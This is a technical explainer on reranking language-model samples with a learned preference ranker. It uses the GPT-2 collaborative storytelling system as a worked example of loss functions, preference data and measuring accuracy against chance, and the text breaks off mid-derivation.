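# Reranking language-model samples with a learned ranker, and what its accuracy over chance shows about human preferences

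## Choosing among several outputs of a language model

Reranking is a way to get better text out of a language model without changing the model. The language model writes several outputs for the same input, a second model scores each of them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Researchers applied the idea to parsers and translation systems long before modern chatbots, and AI companies now use it to raise their models' results on coding and science tests. For open-ended writing, the second model usually learns to predict which of a handful of outputs a person picked as their favourite. Developers then report how often it predicts correctly. This accuracy is only an indirect measure of how well the model has learned what people like, mostly because people disagree with each other and because several outputs can be about equally good.

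### Why one model gives many different outputs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words that it handles as units. Nichols, Gao and Gomez (2020), in *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models*, where they present a system that takes turns with a person in writing a story, give the usual way of breaking that probability up:

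$$P(x) = \prod_{i} P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the whole text, $x_i$ is its $i$-th token, and $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before that one. The formula also gives a way to generate text, called sampling. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the sentence ends. Two runs from the same opening will almost always draw different tokens at some point, and the texts diverge from there. Each resulting text is a candidate, and the language model that wrote it is the generator. A candidate that carries on a given text, such as the next sentence of a story, is a continuation.

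The program draws tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one because very probable text tends to be bad. *RANKGEN* (Krishna, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a "likelihood trap", in which a model's most probable outputs are dull and repetitive. The paper measures text quality with MAUVE, an automatic score for how closely a body of machine-written text resembles human writing. Across four language models and two kinds of text, always taking the most probable token scored an average of 15.4, while nucleus sampling scored 77.3. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a fixed share, here 90%.

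Randomly sampled text contains contradictions, invented facts and lapses of common sense, and these errors lead to further errors. The model is trained to predict each token from the genuine text before it, but in use it predicts from text that includes its own output, so an unlucky draw for the third word becomes part of the context for everything after it.

Two candidates from the same generator can therefore differ a lot in quality. In *Reranking Overgenerated Responses for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Hu, Vulić and colleagues (2022) estimated how much there is to gain from choosing well, using a dialogue system built for practical tasks such as booking a restaurant. They sampled 20 replies at each turn and picked the one that most resembled the reference reply in the dataset. This raised the system's BLEU score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, by 16.2 points.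 Rerankers usable in practice, which had no access to the reference, gained 2.0 to 2.3 points. Part of that gap arose because the first method selected replies by the same measure used to score them. Still, the samples clearly included better replies than the system was giving, but they were hard to identify without the reference.

### The ranker and best-of-N

Suppose a story so far ends with the sentence "The bus broke down two miles short of the village." A generator writes three continuations:

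- A: "The driver said it would be an hour, and later he said it would be two."
- B: "The bus was a bus that had broken down, and the bus was down."
- C: "Everyone got out to push except the man with the goat."

An annotator, a person who chooses between candidates or judges them, reads all three and picks A. This choice is a preference label, which records that this person liked A better than B and C on this occasion. It doesn't record how much better, or whether C was a close second.

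The ranker is a separately trained model that takes the story so far and one continuation as input and outputs a score. Suppose it scores A at 1.1, B at −2.0 and C at 1.4, so the system shows C. The ranker is wrong according to this annotator's label, even though it avoided B and the next annotator might well have chosen C.

The general procedure is best-of-N: sample N candidates and keep the one that the ranker scores highest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rule for a scoring model that checks solutions. In symbols, the system shows candidate number

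$$k = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le N} s(x, y_i)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y_i$ is the $i$-th candidate and $s$ is the score that the ranker gives it. Only the order of the scores matters. Adding ten to all of them would leave the choice unchanged, and the procedure returns something however poor the whole set is. Rho (2025) warns that a ranker trained only on comparisons can end up selecting the least bad of many unacceptable options.

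Reranking appeals to people because it can raise the chance of choosing a good output. Suppose each of a generator's candidates for some opening has a 30% chance of being good. A set of ten then contains at least one good candidate with probability $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. A perfect ranker would raise the success rate from 30% to 97%, a useless one would leave it at 30%, and real rankers fall somewhere in between.

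Brown (2025), in an Oxford thesis on repeated sampling, studied coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. Coverage often grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, over four orders of magnitude. On tasks where a program could check the answers automatically, a small Llama model given many attempts beat a single attempt by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Nobody has an automatic checker for the next line of a story, so there a ranker has to pick out the good continuations.

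### Beam search and retraining

Beam search also considers several options, but it chooses among unfinished texts. The program keeps a short list of partial texts, extends each by a token, keeps the extensions that the generator rates most probable, and repeats. Nichols and colleagues chose a ranker instead because beam search tends to produce repetitive text in open-ended tasks, while a ranker can evaluate a full sentence and can learn something about storytelling from its own training data.

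Experiments by Krishna and colleagues suggest that the score used to choose among samples matters far more than when the choice is made. Without any choosing, MAUVE was 77.3. It fell to 65.2 when they kept the most probable of 20 finished samples according to a language model, and rose to 83.4 when they used their trained ranker to choose among the 20 instead. Using the ranker earlier, to prune the list every 20 tokens as in beam search, raised MAUVE slightly further, to 85.0.

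Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) retrains the generator so that it more often writes outputs that a model of human preferences scores highly. This scoring model is called a reward model, and the same network can also serve as a ranker. Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged, but each use requires generating and scoring N outputs, where the developer can raise or lower N at will. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* does not class best-of-N as training but treats the two as closely related, since both look for outputs with a high reward. Errors in the scoring model cause best-of-N to pick bad outputs and RLHF to train the generator to produce them.

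### From parse trees to human preferences

Reranking is older than neural language models. Around 2000, Michael Collins and others working on parsing, the task of recovering a sentence's grammatical structure, trained a second model to reorder a parser's most probable analyses. The parser could use only local evidence because it built each analysis step by step, while the second model could use any feature of the finished analysis. Most later arguments for reranking are based on the same advantage.

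Machine translation researchers adopted reranking within a few years and kept using it after the move to neural networks. Hu and colleagues describe noisy channel modelling as a widely used method there. It scores a translation partly by how probable the original sentence is given the translation, which penalises fluent output that has lost the meaning. They note that dialogue researchers mostly used reranking on open-ended chatbots, first to get more varied replies and later to get more engaging ones.

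The name "sample-and-rank" comes from Meena, a Google chatbot from early 2020. Meena sampled 20 replies and returned the one with the highest probability under the model itself, without a separate ranker or human judgment. Sampling first limits the damage from the likelihood trap, because the model picks the most probable of 20 random draws rather than the most probable reply overall.

The use of human judgments came from related work at OpenAI. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of a text, asked which was best, and trained a reward model on the answers. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues did much the same with pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Both teams then used the reward model to retrain the generator, an early use of RLHF on language models. The storytelling system of the same year also had a ranker trained on people's choices among continuations,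 but its developers used the ranker only to choose among the generator's outputs.

A year later Karl Cobbe and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model, which they called a verifier, to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, and used it to choose among many sampled solutions. The selection step is identical to a preference ranker's, but the labels record correctness, which doesn't depend on the annotator's taste.

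### Where laboratories use it now

Most public evidence about current practice concerns problems with right answers. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes sampling many independent lines of reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and selecting one, without knowing the true answer, by majority vote, a second language model that checks the work, or a learned scoring model. With the scoring model and compute equivalent to 256 samples, Claude reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and the gains continued past the point where majority voting stopped helping. Anthropic did not offer the method in the model it released.

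Three months later, Anthropic's *Claude 4* announcement described the steps used for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software. The team sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded any that broke the existing visible tests, and used an "internal scoring model" to select the best of the rest. This raised Claude Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. These gains come from the whole procedure, so the scoring model's contribution is unclear. R&D World reported the same procedure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, with a score of 82%, compared with 77.2% for a single run.

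Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* calls the presentation of these scores in a product launch "arguably misleading", because the higher ones came from a version that users could not get. That is a fair complaint about marketing, but the paired scores are still useful evidence about reranking, because they show roughly how much one generator's score can improve when it makes several attempts and one is chosen.

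By 2026, choosing among outputs had become one step in longer procedures. MiniMax's *MaxProof*, a system for writing mathematical proofs, uses a verifier to score a pool of candidate proofs, keeps the best, and has the model repair or rewrite them before the next round of scoring. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that explores several solutions at once and can combine them before answering, whereas best-of-N keeps only one.

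*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) identifies two bottlenecks in generating many solutions and choosing one: selecting the correct solution from a large pool, and the time it takes to generate so many. Its improved verifier raised accuracy on difficult mathematics by up to 6% with 64 candidates. Sometimes people still choose among the outputs. When OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems in February 2026, it presented for some of them the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment" (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). OpenAI first thought its proof for one of the ten was probably correct but later concluded that it was wrong.

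A judgment about a proof or a software patch can be checked, because experts can go through the proof again and hidden tests pass or fail. Stories have no comparable check. The closest substitute is an annotator's choice, which Nichols and colleagues used to test their ranker. Out of ten continuations, the ranker picked the annotator's choice 23.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. That is more than twice the rate expected by chance, but the ranker still missed the annotator's choice in more than three cases out of four. How much of the annotators' preference does such a ranker capture?

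## How the ranker is trained and how it picks

What a ranker captures depends on what it is trained to predict. The storytelling system of Nichols and colleagues is a simple example. On each of its turns, the system uses best-of-N to choose the next sentence of the story.

### Two versions of GPT-2

The generator is GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that OpenAI released in 2019. Nichols and colleagues trained it further on BookCorpus and on about 140,000 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write short fiction based on a suggested premise. They generated text with nucleus sampling, using the 90% cut-off described earlier.

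Before the ranker scores anything, the system discards sentences in which fewer than 60% of the characters are letters, sentences with unbalanced quotation marks, and sentences containing certain profanities or words like "chapter" that don't usually belong inside a story. It keeps sampling until enough sentences pass.

The ranker is a second GPT-2 of the same size that started from the same kind of training on stories. GPT-2 normally ends in a layer that gives a probability for every possible next token. The ranker replaces that layer with a linear layer that outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the network's internal values. The ranker's input is the story so far, a separator marker, one continuation, and the separator marker again.

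The linear layer produces a number at every token, but the system keeps only the last. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its internal state at any token reflects only that token and the ones before it. Only the final marker comes after both the whole story and the whole continuation. If $h(x, y)$ is the internal state there, for story $x$ and continuation $y$, then the raw score is

$$s(x, y) = w^\top h(x, y)$$

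where $w$ holds the weights of the linear layer. The system runs the ranker once for each candidate, so ten candidates need ten runs and no raw score depends on the competing candidates. A softmax then turns the $N$ raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

The softmax doesn't change the order of the candidates, so the system would pick the same candidate without it. It matters in training, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the annotator chooses candidate $i$.

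### Ten scores and one pick

In an example the developers published, the narrator smiles at a man behind him, the man whispers something, and the smile disappears. The human player then adds a line in which the man tells the narrator to meet him behind the alley and bring the money. The table lists the ten candidates for the next sentence, from the ranker's highest score to its lowest, with the longer ones shortened.

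| Continuation | Score |
|---|---|
| "I wish I knew what was going on" | 0.204 |
| "I felt a rush of adrenaline and turned around" | 0.200 |
| "Put it down I want my money." | 0.169 |
| "The lights in the alley flickered …" | 0.146 |
| "When I came back to the alley a few hours later …" | 0.115 |
| "I'm late for work" … | 0.069 |
| "I started walking around looking in and out of the dark …" | 0.048 |
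| "That was how I got out of that date with Jimmy Jim" | 0.037 |
| "I gave him the money as a matter of fact …" | 0.006 |
| "The guards had a stone shard in one of their hands …" | 0.006 |

The system added "I wish I knew what was going on" to the story. The ten scores sum to 1, as softmax outputs should, so their ratios give the differences between the raw scores. The winner's raw score was higher than the runner-up's by $\log(0.204/0.200)$, or about 0.02, and higher than the lowest by about 3.5. The ranker clearly separated the line about the guards and their stone shard from the leading lines, but it barely separated the leading lines from each other. The top two would fit almost any tense scene, and the highest-ranked line that mentions the money came third.

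The value 0.204, read as a prediction, means that an annotator would choose this line about one time in five. This is only one example, but the value is close to the 23.3% of cases in which the ranker's pick matched the annotator's.

### The human choices and the synthetic ones

To collect training data, Nichols and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write stories with the system. Each story had 20 turns. The worker chose one of ten continuations on half of the turns and wrote a sentence on the other half. One of the ten options was a distractor made of randomly chosen words, which other workers had already judged incoherent. The developers discarded any story in which the worker chose a distractor. A careful worker was therefore choosing among nine options, which affects how to read the chance level.

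This produced 2,200 stories. The developers used 2,000 for training, 100 for validation (checking the model during development) and 100 for the final test. Each story has ten human choices, which gives about 20,000 choices for training and 1,000 for the final test.

These choices are the only training data that record anyone's preference among the generator's own sentences, which is what the ranker has to predict in use. But only one person labeled each set of ten, and that person was also writing the story. A worker who wanted the man in the alley to turn out to be harmless would choose a different line from one who wanted a robbery in the story, even if both had the same taste in prose.

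The developers also made synthetic choices from the Reddit stories. They dropped stories with fewer than 35 sentences and used the first sentence of each remaining story as the opening. Each of the next 20 sentences counted as the chosen continuation of the text before it. For each choice, the nine rejected options were sentences from the same story, taken from the 25th onwards.

All ten options in a synthetic choice come from the same human author and usually share characters, setting and style. A ranker can therefore learn which sentence follows from the preceding text, which is a large part of what makes a continuation readable. It can't learn much about taste, because nobody compared the ten sentences, and the rejected ones contain no machine-made errors for it to learn from. It may also learn shortcuts, since a sentence from late in a story can differ from an early one in ways unrelated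 to which sentence comes next.

The developers included eight copies of the human choices to give them more weight, but most of the ranker's training examples were probably still synthetic. The copies amount to 16,000 stories, compared with as many as 140,000 synthetic ones before the length filter, and each synthetic story supplies twice as many choices.

People who build story rankers still make much of their data this way. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) assembled about 100,000 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In roughly 6,000 pairs, people wrote both stories, and the more widely read one counted as chosen. In about 30,000, the chosen story was written by a person, and the rejected one was the same story with a part, such as the ending, rewritten by a language model.

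About 10,000 more pairs came from two language models continuing the same opening. Only one model could see the human author's real continuation, and its version counted as chosen. Xia and colleagues had found that pairing human stories directly with machine-written ones made training converge quickly to a poor result, because the two differed so obviously in quality and surface features. The labels in the last two groups rest on assumptions about which story is better, and the team checked each assumption on only 20 examples.

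### The loss for a choice among N

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the ranker predicted the annotator's choice. Suppose the annotator chose candidate $b$. The ranker gave that choice probability $p_b$, and good weights are those that make the observed choices probable. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a quantity to minimise:

$$L = -\log p_b = -s_b + \log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}$$

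This is the standard loss for a softmax over options. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used it for choices among four continuations. Its ranker was also a 774M GPT-2 with a linear layer on top. If a ranker gives all ten candidates the same score, the loss is $\log 10$, or about 2.30. In the alley example, the loss would have been 1.61 if the annotator had chosen the line about adrenaline, and 5.12 if they had chosen the one about the stone shard.

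The derivative of the loss shows what a training step does:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_b} = p_b - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = p_j \quad \text{for } j \neq b$$

Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss. If the annotator had chosen the adrenaline line, the training step would push its score up with strength 0.800. It would push the score of "I wish I knew what was going on" down with strength 0.204 and the stone shard's score down with strength 0.006. Among the candidates the annotator didn't choose, the step lowers the scores of those the ranker rated highly the most and barely changes the scores that were already low.

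With two candidates, a winner $w$ and a loser $l$, the formula simplifies:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_w}}{e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_w - s_l)}} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, the usual loss for training reward models, named after a 1952 model of paired comparisons. For the top two lines in the alley example, that model gives the winner a 50.5% probability of being preferred.

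Both losses depend only on differences between scores, so the data don't determine where zero is. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original generator's outputs. This makes the scores stable but doesn't establish what score is good enough.

Ranking every candidate gives more information than picking only a favourite. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains on whole rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which repeats the softmax choice to pick the best of $k$ candidates, then the best of the remaining $k-1$, and so on. With two candidates, this model also becomes Bradley-Terry. The storytelling data support only the first step, because workers picked one line out of ten and did not rank the other nine.

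Ziegler and colleagues offered annotators four options so that they could read the context once for several comparisons. In early experiments, they also found that people struggled to give consistent numerical ratings. The number of options can be changed with a setting in OpenAI's published code, which is how the hobbyist project described in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* switched from best-of-four labels to pairs. That write-up describes the method as training a network "to imitate human critics, not experts".

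### Data with one winner and one loser

For many preference datasets, an annotator or another model picks the best of N sampled candidates, but the dataset stores only the winner and one loser, either a random one or the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar worked out what a ranker learns from such pairs under the Bradley-Terry loss in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026). They assume that a hidden score orders all possible outputs and that the annotator always picks the candidate with the highest score.

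Their cleanest case draws the loser separately from the generator. The learned score is then

$$r(y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} + c$$

where $P_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability that the generator writes $y$, $P_{\text{best}}(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is the best of N samples, and $c$ is a constant for the given context. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the generator's outputs that are no better than $y$. For $y$ to win, the other $N-1$ samples must all be worse, so if no single text is very likely, the ratio is close to $N F(y)^{N-1}$ and

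$$r(y) \approx (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

A better output always gets a higher score, but the learned score separates bad outputs from mediocre ones far more than good ones from very good ones. With N = 10, moving from the 10th percentile of the generator's outputs to the 50th adds 14.5 to the score, moving from the 50th to the 90th adds 5.3, and moving from the 90th to the 95th adds only 0.5. Best-of-N, however, mostly involves choosing among good outputs.

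If the winner is instead paired with the worst of another N samples, the formula becomes roughly $(N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)}$, and moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile adds 6.7 to the score. With either pairing, the score measures where an output ranks among this generator's outputs, so it would change with a different generator even if people's tastes stayed the same.

Real datasets usually take the loser from the same N samples as the winner, and no exact formula exists for that case. The better of two outputs always wins when they are compared, so a ranker with unlimited scores could keep reducing the loss by widening the gap between their scores. Pukdee and colleagues proved that if the scores have a fixed limit, the result approaches the cleaner case as N grows, and faster when the loser is the worst candidate.

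A larger N widens the gaps between scores, which makes the order easier to learn from few pairs. But it also concentrates the data on comparisons with the very best outputs, leaving few between middling ones. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, choosing from two candidates beat choosing from eight by up to ten percentage points. On real prompts, with a reward model in place of the annotator, 2,048 pairs from sets of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs from sets of two, and the smaller sets never overtook the larger ones. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful.

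By that advice, ten options was a sensible number for the storytelling system, which had only about 20,000 human choices. Keeping all the losers was also sensible, because the worst of the ten was nearly always the distractor. A dataset of only winners and worst losers would have taught the ranker mainly to recognise random words.

The theory's conclusion that the learned order is correct holds only if there is one correct order and the annotator always follows it. Story writers on Mechanical Turk don't meet that condition.

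### Rankers that write out their reasoning

The storytelling ranker is a scalar ranker, meaning it reads a candidate and outputs a number. A generative ranker is a language model that gives its judgment in words, often after writing out an analysis.

Some designs fall in between. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a summary was excellent. They scored 64 summaries by the probability of "Yes" and picked the highest. They found this method more accurate than the usual scalar training, and it needs no written reasoning.

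*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative ranker for story continuations. The ranker reads the character profiles, the plot so far, an outline and two continuations, writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence and originality, and then picks the better continuation. Professional screenwriters had already made this choice for more than 4,000 pairs, but without explaining why, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the explanations. They kept only the explanations that favoured the screenwriter's choice regardless of which continuation was shown first, and trained the ranker to imitate the remaining 1,400 or so.

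The team then trained the ranker with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on further pairs where several strong models agreed. The ranker received a reward of +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one, adjusted for its confidence. The finished ranker agreed with human judges on 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The team describes this as a substantial improvement over traditional approaches.

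In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with pairs of Reddit stories labelled by upvotes. A scalar ranker and a generative one that answered only "A" or "B" both reached 78% accuracy, and writing out reasoning first lowered accuracy to 72%. This may be because their reasoning ranker only imitated explanations by GPT-4.1, while the one by Li and colleagues was also rewarded for correct verdicts. Fein and colleagues also had 43,827 training pairs, which may be enough for a scalar ranker to do well without reasoning.

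*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and collaborators, tests rankers on pairs of creative texts that are both correct and similar in length. Averaged over two languages, the four scalar rankers score 52.7% and the three generative rankers that reason score about 65%, though one of the three gets only 50.3% in Chinese. The abstract reports 81.8% for generative rankers, which makes this the strongest-sounding evidence for reasoning, but that figure is the best model's score in English.

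Two of the scalar rankers also have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Reasoning rankers still score higher, but by around 12 points instead of 29. Unlike Fein and colleagues' ranker, none of the scalar rankers in that comparison was built specifically for judging stories.

Broader tests mostly favour scalar rankers for writing and generative ones for reasoning. In *RMGAP* (2026), one leading scalar ranker scored 67.7% on writing and 65.9% on reasoning, while a generative one scored 62.4% on writing and 65.7% on reasoning. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), scalar rankers did better overall, but generative ones did better on reasoning tasks.

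Reasoning also takes more compute. Finding the best of ten candidates through pairwise verdicts takes nine comparisons in a knockout, each with perhaps hundreds of tokens of analysis, while a scalar ranker scores ten inputs without generating text. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of tokens with a single model that first answers "A" or "B" and reasons only when its probabilities show low confidence. The larger version averaged 77.6% on three general benchmarks with quick answers alone, 84.2% when it always reasoned, and 84.3% when it reasoned selectively. Selective reasoning used 22.5% fewer tokens than constant reasoning.

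Lee and colleagues combined the two types differently. Their generator writes an evaluation of every candidate, and a scalar ranker takes the evaluation and the candidates as input. Training rewards the generator for text that helps the scalar ranker predict the human order. They measured agreement with the human order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. On mathematics, the combination raised tau from 0.606 for an ordinary scalar ranker to 0.685. On general instructions and conversation, it raised tau only from 0.649 to 0.662.

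## Measuring accuracy against chance

Researchers report accuracy on pairs for some rankers and on sets of four or ten for others, so the numbers can't be compared directly. A ranker that scores 68% on pairs may be no better than one that scores 23.3% on sets of ten.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the ranker's highest-scoring candidate is the one the annotator chose. For $M$ choices among $N$ candidates each, with $b_i$ standing for the annotator's choice in case $i$,

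$$a = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_{1 \le j \le N} s(x_i, y_{ij}) = b_i\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the ranker scores the preferred candidate above the other. The chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, which is $1/N$ for top-1 accuracy and 50% for pairs. Top-1 accuracy is the stricter measure when there are more than two candidates. As *RMGAP* points out, a single rival with a higher score turns the whole case into a failure.

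### The storytelling result

The storytelling ranker picked the worker's continuation in 229 of 1,000 choices (22.9%) on the validation set and 233 of 1,000 (23.3%) on the test set, against a chance level of 10%. The similar test result is mildly reassuring, because developers see validation results while adjusting a model and can overfit to them.

Nichols and colleagues treat accuracy as a stand-in for how often the ranker picks the best continuation. They note that it is less useful because annotators vary and several continuations may be equally good. They conclude that the ranker can "capture the preferences of human annotators to an extent". This is fair but vague, and some arithmetic on the published numbers makes it more precise.

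### How uncertain the figure is

The ranker's accuracy on those 1,000 test choices is exactly 23.3%, and running it again would give the same result. Its accuracy on new stories is uncertain. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy, and warns that evaluators often fail to say which one they mean.

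Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent cases:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.233 \times 0.767}{1000}} \approx 0.0134$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 20.7% to 25.9%.

The choices aren't independent, because they come from 100 stories with ten choices each, and a single worker made all ten choices in each story. If that worker liked bizarre plot turns and the ranker favoured conventional lines, the ranker would probably get most of the ten wrong. The choices in a story also share a plot, and each chosen line becomes part of the context for the next choice. We therefore learn less about new stories from ten choices in one story than from ten choices in ten different stories.

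*GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction from survey research, Kish's design effect, which is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average group size, which is ten, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same story. With $\rho = 0.1$, the interval widens to 19.7% to 26.9%. In the most extreme case, $\rho = 1$, the ranker gets either all ten choices in a story right or all ten wrong, and the interval is $\sqrt{10}$ times as wide as the original, from about 15% to 32%. Even this interval excludes the chance level, so the ranker is almost certainly better than guessing.

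The effect of grouping on the standard error varies widely between datasets. On tests that ask several questions about each reading passage, Miller found that correcting for grouping made the standard error 1.10 times as large on one test and 3.05 times as large on another. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a model that used features of the text, such as length and relevance, predicted people's preferences in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs. The standard error was 0.4 percentage points after allowing for several pairs coming from the same person, barely more than the 0.37 given by the simple formula. The accuracy is about 12 standard errors above chance, so the model almost certainly does better than guessing, but only by 4.8 percentage points.

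The developers could find the storytelling interval by resampling whole stories, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does with grouped data. They would draw 100 stories at random from the test set, allowing repeats, compute the accuracy, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results would be the interval. If some workers wrote several stories each, the developers should resample workers instead. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the standard formulas can fail on small grouped datasets, even with a correction, but 100 stories is above the rough minimum of 50 groups that *GYROval* mentions.

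### The distractor raises the chance level

The distractor is never the right answer in the test data, because the developers discarded every story in which a worker chose it. Someone who guesses among the other nine would be right 1/9 of the time, or 11.1%.

Avoiding random words is easy for a language model. This ranker also had roughly 20,000 examples to learn from, because the distractor lost every human choice in its training data. So 11.1% is the fairer chance level.

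The correction is small, but it affects the paper's claim that the ranker beats chance "by a factor of over two". Against a chance rate of 10%, the factor is 2.33, and it stays above two even at the bottom of the 20.7% to 25.9% interval. Against 11.1%, the factor is 2.10, and it falls to 1.86 at the bottom of the interval. The ranker still clearly beats chance, but perhaps not by a factor of two.

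### Why multiples of chance don't compare

Accuracy expressed as a multiple of chance is a poor measure of skill because its maximum depends on the number of options. A perfect ranker scores twice chance when choosing between two candidates and ten times chance when choosing among ten.

In an example from vision science, Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, calculate the best possible accuracy for an observer who has to find the one signal among several stimuli. It is 74% with two stimuli, 64% with three and 58% with four. The signal is equally distinct each time, but accuracy as a multiple of chance rises from 1.5 to 1.9 to 2.3.

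A chance-corrected score is steadier:

$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ is the chance level. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match. In the vision example it is 0.48, 0.46 and 0.44, so it still depends on the number of options, but much less. For the storytelling ranker it is $(0.233 - 0.1)/0.9$, or about 0.15, and about 0.14 with the fairer chance level. The ranker covers roughly a seventh of the distance between guessing and always matching the worker. Always matching is probably an impossible target, since people disagree, and the next section estimates how much lower the accuracy ceiling is.

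The value of $c$ can differ from one divided by the number of options. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two judges, has the same formula, but $c$ is calculated from how often each judge gives each verdict. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a human panel and a panel of language models compared systems that answer questions about code. The possible verdicts were a win for either system or a tie. The panels agreed 88.2% of the time, giving a kappa of 0.725. These figures imply that $c$ was about 57%, compared with the 33% that three equally common verdicts would give.

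*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compares its preference model's 72.8% accuracy on pairs with a majority baseline of 55.0%, the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. The chance-corrected score is 0.40 with that baseline and 0.46 with the usual 50%.

### Converting ten options to two

To compare the storytelling ranker with rankers tested on pairs, we need to estimate how often it would score the worker's choice above one randomly chosen alternative. Psychologists have long had a method for this, because they run experiments in which people pick a signal out of two or more options.

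The simplest version assumes that the scores of the unchosen candidates follow a normal distribution. The score of the chosen candidate follows a normal distribution with the same spread, but with a mean that is $d'$ standard deviations higher. The formula that Das and Geisler give for accuracy among $N$ options then becomes

$$P_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

Here $\phi(x - d')$ is the probability density of the chosen candidate scoring $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that one unchosen candidate scores less than $x$. Raising it to the power $N-1$ gives the probability that all the unchosen candidates do. With two options, the formula simplifies to

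$$P_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

because the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$.

Setting $N = 10$ and $P_{10} = 0.233$ gives $d' \approx 0.63$ and a pairwise accuracy of $\Phi(0.45)$, or about 67%. If only the nine real options count, $d'$ is about 0.57 and the pairwise accuracy about 65.5%. So a top-1 accuracy that sounds low corresponds to a fairly ordinary pairwise accuracy. But a shift of 0.63 standard deviations is modest, and the scores of chosen and unchosen continuations overlap heavily.

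This is a calculation, not a measurement, and its assumptions are only roughly true:

- The scores are independent of each other, an assumption that R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*, the manual page for a function that does this calculation, states explicitly. A boost shared by all ten candidates would do no harm, because only their order matters.
- All the unchosen candidates come from the same distribution. The distractor clearly doesn't.
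- The shift is the same for every choice. In reality some sets of ten contain an obvious favourite and others contain several near-ties.
- The distributions are normal and equally spread.

The last assumption matters more than it might seem to. Smith (1982), in *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, also describes a calculation based on Luce's choice model, in which being the right option multiplies a candidate's weight by a factor $\lambda$:

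$$P_N = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + N - 1}$$

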